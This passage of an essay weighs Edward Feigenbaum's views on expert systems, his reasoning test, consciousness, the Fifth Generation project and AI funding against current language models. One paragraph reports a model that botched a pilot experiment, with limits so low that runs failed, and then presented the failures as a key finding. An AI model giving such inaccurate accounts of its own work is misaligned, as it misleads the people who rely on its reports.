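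A single program that worked at an expert level in most fields would also count against his view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one model that does online research, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there, but with gaps where it fell well behind people.

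The unevenness gives Feigenbaum some support. The research group Epoch AI rates models on a common scale built from many benchmarks. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind the earlier Claude Fable 5.1. But those gaps are small compared with the gap between MYCIN and PUFF, neither of which could do the other's job at all.

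Learning a new task from practice is a harder test, because a model can rely less on what it has read. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they learned from their mistakes. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence they did. Today's models are general in what they can do, so Feigenbaum's denial looks wrong if he meant that each domain would need its own program. The denial has held up better as a claim about where ability comes from, since so much of the models' ability depends on what they have already read.

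### Studying people and improving on them

Feigenbaum thought the best way to progress toward the ultra-intelligent computer was to study how people behave. He told Nilsson that scientists were better at discovering things than at inventing them, and that there were billions of intelligent examples walking around. He said evolution may have produced the best hunter, or perhaps the best eyes, without producing the best thinker, so researchers who found a principle of human thought should try to improve on it rather than just copy it.

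DENDRAL fits this advice well. The group learned from Djerassi how a chemist rules out structures, and the program then applied those rules to a complete list of candidates, which no chemist would have the patience to do. Language models fit it less well. Their builders had them imitate what people wrote, rather than discovering how people think and programming that. Their networks are also loosely based on the brain, which Feigenbaum had set aside. Their improvement on people came partly from training that rewarded correct answers, however the model reached them.

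Researchers may therefore achieve one variety of the prize without the other. Feigenbaum said either would have made Newell and Simon very happy. His method would have advanced both at once, since each discovery about human thought would also have supplied a part for the machine. A language model can surpass people at a task while researchers learn little more about how people do it, so it could bring the ultra-intelligent computer much closer while adding little to a model of the mind.

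### The Feigenbaum test

In 1950 Turing proposed a test in which a human judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine. If the judge could not tell which was which, people should call the machine intelligent. Feigenbaum liked the test but thought it combined too many abilities in one judgment. A program with Einstein's gift for physical theory would fail if it was bad at ordinary conversation. In 2003 he proposed a version that tested the quality of reasoning instead, and named it the Feigenbaum Test to avoid "polluting Turing's legacy".

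The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a computer plays against a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field judges. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The players can keep to the technical language of the field, so the computer doesn't need to make small talk. It passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human player.

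Under this rule, a computer could pass about half the time even if experts in every field could usually recognise it. Suppose the judge in each field can identify the computer 70 per cent of the time. Over 40 games, each judge has about an 80 per cent chance of doing clearly better than guesswork. The chance that all three do so, and the computer therefore fails, is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. Feigenbaum suggested repeating the game with different pairs of people to improve the statistics, but he didn't say how many games there should be.

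Feigenbaum expected his test to be easier than Turing's because it needed deep knowledge of a few subjects instead of broad common sense. In *Some Scientific and Engineering Challenges for the Mid-term Future Of AI* (2004), he thought computers might meet such challenges in 20 to 30 years (2024 to 2034), "or even less if we focus and get busy".

Computers seem to have passed Turing's test first. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, attributed this to people's tendency to see intelligence in anything with human mannerisms. He mentioned a version of ChatGPT that its testers had told to sound like a young, slangy introvert. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reported similar doubts from experts marking the test's 75th anniversary. Feigenbaum's expert judges would be harder to sway with such mannerisms. Nobody seems to have published a full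 trial of his test, so whether a current model would pass is unknown.

Epoch AI has done something comparable with its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its employees, so a score of 100 per cent would mean it could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best two models averaged 65 per cent. They warned that this did not mean the models were 65 per cent of the way to automation, because the models might have earned the easier marks. They added that an employee who handed in the same work would have had to redo it.

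The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgment. In one failure that would have interested Feigenbaum's judges, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

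Newer models did no better on the employee standard in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met it, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark scale.

Epoch's study and Feigenbaum's test both rely on people who know the work, but they measure different things. Epoch's graders assess a finished product, whether or not they can tell that a machine produced it, while Feigenbaum's judges only have to decide which participant is the machine. A model could discuss astrophysics competently and still botch an experiment that takes a week. It could also fail Feigenbaum's test by being too good. He wrote that an ultra-intelligent computer would be easy to identify because no human colleague could have produced its results.

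The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 looks like a result of that kind. The machine did not find it alone, and one proof does not show that a machine can outthink people in general. But Feigenbaum hoped only for "some" such results by about 2053, and the first arguably came 27 years early. His longer figures from 2007 now look much too cautious. It is still hard to say that the whole prize has arrived, because Epoch's results show that models can be far above human level in mathematics and still fall short of a competent employee at ordinary research.

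### Mr. Data and consciousness

On Entitled Opinions in 2014, Harrison asked how far AI was from Mr. Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Feigenbaum answered that Data was like an expert system because he knew a lot about his specialties but very little of what everyone else on the ship knew. He thought this was why audiences found Data charming. He said existing programs could already do that kind of specialist work, but without Data's fluent language. Harrison suggested that Data lacked attunement, a philosophers' term for being in tune with one's surroundings and other people. Feigenbaum thought this was also a matter of knowledge that Data had never acquired.

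Language models turned out rather unlike Data. They are fluent, have some knowledge of nearly everything, and can usually explain a joke that would have baffled him. Their weaknesses are less predictable than his, so it is harder to know when to trust them.

Harrison then raised the old idea that thinking begins in wonder, when someone realizes they don't know something. Feigenbaum said AI researchers understood reasonably well how a program could identify gaps in its knowledge, and that learning should start there. Part of this is easy for an expert system like MYCIN, which can detect that a fact about a patient is missing and request it. But if its builders left out a disease, the program cannot detect the omission and may diagnose the closest disease it includes. A language model does not even have a list of rules to check. Feigenbaum was probably too optimistic, since GPT-6 Astra's mistake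 with the pilot experiment shows that a capable model can still be wrong about what it has established.

Feigenbaum treated consciousness as a separate question. He considered it an "epiphenomenon", though he said some people considered it fundamental. He explained this with the parts of a program like EPAM. The immediate memory holds about seven symbols, a larger working memory holds perhaps 300 to 1,000, and a long-term memory holds the rest. In his view, consciousness is what is in working memory. When people wake up with the answer to a problem, other processes have worked on it outside working memory and delivered only the result. He concluded that machines of this kind already had a consciousness, consisting of whatever they were working on.

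Philosophers use the word differently. Epiphenomenalism is the doctrine that physical events cause conscious experiences but the experiences cause nothing. Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which has no influence on the engine. But the contents of working memory influence what a program does next. If EPAM is holding the syllable DAX, for example, the syllable determines which test EPAM applies. So if consciousness is the contents of working memory, it affects what the program does, and the philosophical doctrine is false. Feigenbaum seems to have meant only that consciousness is a by-product of ordinary information processing and needs no special ingredient.

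Feigenbaum recommended Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* as the best single book on consciousness. Like Feigenbaum, Dennett thought that consciousness needed no special ingredient. But the book argues at length against the idea that everything conscious comes together in one place in the mind, and working memory, as Feigenbaum described it, looks a lot like such a place.

A strong objection to Feigenbaum's definition of consciousness is that it counts too many things as conscious. A pocket calculator holds two numbers in a small memory while adding 7 and 5. By his definition it is conscious of them, yet hardly anyone believes that it feels like anything to be a calculator. He could accept that the calculator is slightly conscious, or he could add a condition, such as being able to report what is in memory. But a programmer could easily make the calculator print the numbers it is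 holding, and that would not seem to give it experiences either. His account may well explain why people can report some of their thoughts and not others, but it gives no reason to think that a machine with a working memory feels anything.

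## Economic and social effects, and his judgments on AI's history

Feigenbaum also had practical hopes for AI, and he built his 1995 Turing Award lecture, "How the 'What' becomes the 'How'", around one of them.

### Telling a computer what to do

The subject was the What-How spectrum, Feigenbaum's scale from telling a computer each step (how) to telling it only the goal (what). As an invented example, suppose a traveller must reach an airport 30 miles away by 9:00 and can average 40 miles an hour.

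At the "how" end, a programmer writes instructions for single operations on numbered memory cells: load the distance from cell 100, divide it by the speed in cell 101, store the result in cell 102, load the arrival time from cell 103, subtract the number in cell 102, and store the answer in cell 104. In his 2007 Computer History Museum interview with Nilsson, Feigenbaum recalled that his own first instructions were just numbers, such as 005 0100, which probably meant "load cell 100". In the middle, the programmer writes departure = arrival − distance ÷ speed, and a program called a compiler translates the formula into machine instructions. Both versions give 8:15. At the "what" end, the traveller types "Get me to the airport by nine." Before it needs any formula, the computer must find out where the traveller is, how bad the traffic will be and whether a train would be better.

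Feigenbaum had seen the middle stage begin. As a summer trainee at IBM in 1956, he heard John Backus describe Fortran, which Backus's team was writing a few floors up. Back at Carnegie, Alan Perlis was finishing a similar compiler. It had many bugs, and it filled 1,998 of the 2,000 words of storage on the school's new computer, so only two words were left for fixing them.

Feigenbaum thought an ideal AI program would take a user's goal and figure out the steps itself, using what it knew of the user's habits and work. He called this "super-compilation". In the lecture, he applied the idea to software. People would describe the system they wanted, and a program would reason out how to build it. Researchers had been holding meetings on automatic programming since 1970, but he admitted to Nilsson that they "never really got that far".

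A programmer can now describe a program in ordinary English, and a language model will write the code, run it and correct many of its own mistakes. The programmer spends more time directing and reviewing and less time writing code line by line. This way of working is close to what Feigenbaum wanted.

The program's work needs review because people leave much unstated when they give it a goal. A compiler can translate a formula reliably because the formula has an exact meaning, but a program given a goal has to guess the rest, and somebody has to check its guesses. The traveller who wants to reach the airport by nine, for example, presumably doesn't want to spend $400 on the ride, but never said so. Feigenbaum's ideal program would have guessed better because it knew its user, but he and Nilsson did not discuss checking its guesses.

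At the Computer History Museum's 2018 meeting, he extended the idea to everyday machines. He had just bought a car with a 600-page manual and wished he could tell the car, or PowerPoint, what he wanted. He called AI "the ultimate translator" and predicted that it would work between people and complicated machines, doing small problem-solving jobs, so that manufacturers could add as many functions as they liked. He was right about the direction but underestimated the size of the jobs. People now give AI software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

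### Libraries, street maps and Lederberg's law

Feigenbaum also expected AI to change libraries. On Entitled Opinions in 2014, Harrison read out part of a paper Feigenbaum published in the 1990s. It quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined people in the future marvelling that the books in a library once didn't talk to each other. Feigenbaum called the traditional library dead because people have to find a book and read it to get an answer. He wanted libraries of "actionable thoughts" that would answer questions directly and connect with related ideas elsewhere.

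Harrison objected that literary critics already make books speak to each other. Feigenbaum didn't really reply, and talked instead about how cultures pass on knowledge. Much of the library he described now exists, because a language model can answer a question or compare two authors in seconds. But a model blends the texts it was trained on, so unless it looks up its sources, a reader may not be able to tell which book an answer came from.

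He thought a company could collect the street knowledge that self-driving cars needed for every city and sell it to carmakers such as Toyota and Audi. When he suggested this to someone at Google, he learned that Google was already aiming to do it. He didn't think Google planned to go into the car business itself. Google's self-driving car project became Waymo, which runs its own taxi service, so the street knowledge was valuable mainly as part of a larger business.

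Feigenbaum came closest to a general view of whose work machines would take over in a joke he called "Lederberg's law", "everything is automatable up to but not including what I do". For years he had asked Lederberg, a geneticist, why he kept steering the group toward chemistry and medicine when he could have been their expert in genetics. Lederberg agreed in the 1970s to MOLGEN, a project on genetic engineering, and he had a better reason for waiting than the joke suggests. Somebody would have had to write down a century of knowledge about genetics, whereas genetic engineering had only just begun.

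MOLGEN's results suggest that experts had less to fear than the joke implies. The group wrote programs that did the expert work of planning experiments, and a simpler package that searched DNA sequences for patterns. About 300 people in biology departments and drug companies used the sequence package over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Feigenbaum recalled that nobody asked for the planners, because biologists could still plan such experiments easily themselves. But they could not search a sequence thousands of letters long by eye. They wanted help with the work that people did badly, whether or not it required intelligence.

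### The Fifth Generation

Feigenbaum reached his largest audience with *The Fifth Generation* (1983). He told Nilsson that he had seen Japan's plan for a national computer project early, through his contacts there. The Japanese planned to build parallel computers, which divide work among many processors, and run knowledge-based programs on them. They chose the European programming language Prolog over LISP, the usual American language for AI, partly because critics had called them imitators.

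Feigenbaum wanted senators, officials and business leaders to know what American researchers had achieved in computing and that Japan intended to close the gap with the United States. He had lectured on this around the country so much that his doctor told him to travel less. Pamela McCorduck listened to the lectures, questioned him for dozens or perhaps hundreds of hours, and did the writing.

Feigenbaum said the book sold about 500,000 copies, including translations, some of them unauthorised. Sales of 25,000 were considered good for a book of this kind. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico came to ask him whether the United States was falling behind. Feigenbaum also said the book had "a huge influence" in winning support among congressional staff for Strategic Computing, a programme that Robert Kahn planned at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

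Others give more of the credit to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper sold the programme to Washington because he was more willing than Kahn to name specific applications. Both accounts could be true, since the book may have made Congress worry about Japan and Cooper may have given Congress specific applications to fund. But the claim of a huge influence rests mainly on Feigenbaum's word, and he had an interest in the outcome, since Strategic Computing went on to fund his laboratory's research on parallel computing.

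His figure of about $1 billion for the Japanese project looks too high. Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* in June 1992, as the project was winding down, that Japan had spent more than $400 million. Feigenbaum may have included money that the planners expected companies to add. His figure is closer to the cost of the American response, Strategic Computing, which *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative. If those figures are right, the United States spent more than twice as much as Japan.

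Pollack wrote that the Japanese project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Pollack's assessment was a journalist's, not a technical evaluation. An American panel reported on Japan's knowledge-based systems in 1993, but it was hardly independent, since Feigenbaum chaired it.

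His account of his own parallel computing research suggests one reason such machines struggled. He told Nilsson that ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every three years, and that this put the companies selling multiprocessor machines out of business. That rate is too high, since the usual estimate of a doubling every 18 months gives a factor of four in three years. But his point holds even at the slower rate, because a machine with eight processors can be at most about eight times as fast as a machine with one, so single-processor machines would catch up after three doublings, or four and a half years.

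By 2007 manufacturers were putting several processors on one chip, and Feigenbaum wanted people to go back to his laboratory's old papers. Parallel computing did become essential to AI, though in a different way. Brad Allen told the 2018 meeting that machine learning became successful partly because graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, could run large neural networks. The Japanese planners were right to combine AI with parallel machines, but they expected the AI to consist of logical rules.

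Feigenbaum later studied Japan's software industry and found it surprisingly small. While teaching in Kyoto in 1993, he took students to interview software companies. The leading databases there were American, and Microsoft was beating the main Japanese maker of word processors. He called the resulting article "Japanese Software: Where's the Walkman?" In a 2002 book with a former student, he attributed the industry's weakness to poor conditions for start-ups and recommended special economic zones. The publisher rushed out a Japanese edition for a debate in the legislature, but he judged the book's effect "close to zero".

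His verdict overlooks video games, in which Japanese companies led the world. Even so, ten years after writing a bestseller about Japan's challenge in computing, he found that the country had almost no counterpart to Microsoft or Oracle. He and Nilsson did not discuss whether this changed his view of the book.

### Why the expert-system companies failed

American start-ups in Feigenbaum's field did badly too. He helped found IntelliGenetics in 1980 to sell the DNA sequence package as a service. Academic users left as soon as they had to pay, because the University of Wisconsin gave away something similar. The company became IntelliCorp and turned to software for building expert systems.

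Its managers believed that companies made money from products, not services, which Feigenbaum called "quite a big fiction". They spent heavily on products and did less to help customers with large problems. The products sold poorly. Customers' research groups used them to learn how to build an expert system, then rewrote the system in a more conventional language, partly because their computing departments insisted on getting rid of LISP.

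Teknowledge planned to sell an industrial version of EMYCIN, the empty shell of MYCIN. After a dispute with Stanford over the rights, it spent $1 million writing its own shell. Feigenbaum recalled that by the time the shell was ready, a competitor was selling a modest variation for $99. Teknowledge would have had to sell more than 10,000 copies at that price to recover the $1 million, and Stanford had sent out only hundreds of copies of EMYCIN. The company also won many industrial contracts, but Feigenbaum said that it was badly run and that its chief executive was good at raising money but poor at building a company.

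Feigenbaum blamed the managers, which was convenient for a founder, but he also gave evidence against that explanation. He said nobody could have run Peter Hart's company, Syntelligence, any better, and he could not explain why it failed.

The knowledge principle suggests a simpler reason. If nearly all the value of an expert system was in its knowledge, and the inference engine was just a little logic, then the companies were selling the part that was easy to copy to customers who already had the experts. Feigenbaum didn't put it this way, but it would explain both the $99 competitor and the customers who rewrote their systems. He did agree that there was some truth in Nilsson's suggestion that Feigenbaum's own book of case studies, *The Rise of the Expert Company*, had shown businesses they could manage without an AI supplier. At DuPont, one of the book's cases, employees built their own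 systems with cheap tools on personal computers.

Expert systems outlasted the industry built around them. Reid Smith, who had spent 30 years on the programme committee of a conference on AI applications, told the 2018 meeting that authors now wrote less about expert systems because everybody used them, just as authors didn't mention whether they had used Fortran.

### Funding and the AI winters

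Feigenbaum was quicker to admit failure in business than in research. He told Nilsson that DARPA had supported AI from 1963 to 2007 "basically undiminished". He also mentioned a recent conference on what went wrong in AI, "as if something went wrong".

Historians usually describe at least two AI winters, periods when money and interest dried up. Technology's Stories dates DARPA's first cuts to around 1970, when the thinking machines researchers had promised failed to appear. It quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that many researchers had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration" in their promises to the agency. Such cuts were serious because the field had grown largely on public money, most of it from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

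Feigenbaum himself supplied some of the evidence against his claim. He told Nilsson that DARPA needed a report every so often arguing that AI research was valuable, and that Newell called him in 1972 to say it was his turn to write one. In his notes on the papers he gave to Stanford, Feigenbaum recalled "great concern" about research funding in 1989, partly because of events at DARPA. He and others took the matter to Tom Campbell, a congressman who had taught at Stanford. At about that time his own laboratory was falling apart for lack of steady funding, though he said this was because he and senior colleagues didn't want to write proposals.

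He was right that DARPA never abandoned AI, and "undiminished" may fairly describe how it treated his group in the 1960s and 1970s, but it doesn't describe the field as a whole.

His better argument that nothing had gone wrong was that AI's successes tend to leave the field and take new names. A program for telling X's from O's appeared in *Computers and Thought* in 1963, and a year later optical character recognition was a field of its own. Computer vision and computational linguistics followed the same path. Judging AI only by what still carries its name therefore underrates it. But these useful offshoots don't refute the historians' complaint that researchers made promises they did not keep.

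Strategic Computing had some of the same trouble. Its planned applications included an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. The review essay *ARPA and SCI* judges the results mixed, perhaps because many of the goals were premature.

Feigenbaum admired Kahn's plan and complained that one history of it was written by "a historian with an agenda". He said the historian wanted to show that Kahn had been looking after his friends in the DARPA community instead of pursuing a vision. He didn't name the book, but he almost certainly meant Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). He gave Nilsson no example of unfairness, and he belonged to that community himself, since the programme had funded his laboratory. *ARPA and SCI* describes the book as focusing on competing philosophies of forecasting and developing technology,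 a much broader subject than favouritism. The book could still be unfair to Kahn, but Feigenbaum's complaint alone is little reason to think so.

### Jobs, weapons and control

Feigenbaum said much less about the harm AI might do. In the Nilsson interview, the Entitled Opinions programme and the 2018 session on machine learning, he said nothing about whether AI would put people out of work, or whether people might misuse it or lose control of it. Nobody asked him about these subjects, so his silence is not evidence that he thought them unimportant.

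People were already discussing these subjects in the 1960s. Technology's Stories describes how fears of "cybernation", or automation by computer, spread during that decade, when President Lyndon Johnson set up a national committee on technology and automation. I. J. Good's 1965 article on the ultraintelligent machine called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Feigenbaum took his goal from Good but did not mention Good's condition in any of the three recordings.

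Feigenbaum talked freely about military uses. His group did the submarine-tracking work at a company off campus because Stanford had stopped hosting classified research after the Vietnam War protests. While he was at the Air Force, he helped with projects at an Army expert-systems centre in the Pentagon basement and tried to get the military to make more use of the blackboard design. He described all this as a technical challenge or a chance to be useful, and did not discuss whether a machine should ever decide to use force.

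Feigenbaum's notes on his papers mention that in 1986 the director of Stanford's arms-control centre suggested a meeting about an expert system for crises, such as a nuclear confrontation or an earthquake, when people would need a lot of knowledge quickly. Feigenbaum had been at a lunch about the idea with Lederberg, but remembered nothing about it. He did remember a lot of talk about crisis management in the 1980s, and as far as he knew, nothing came of it.
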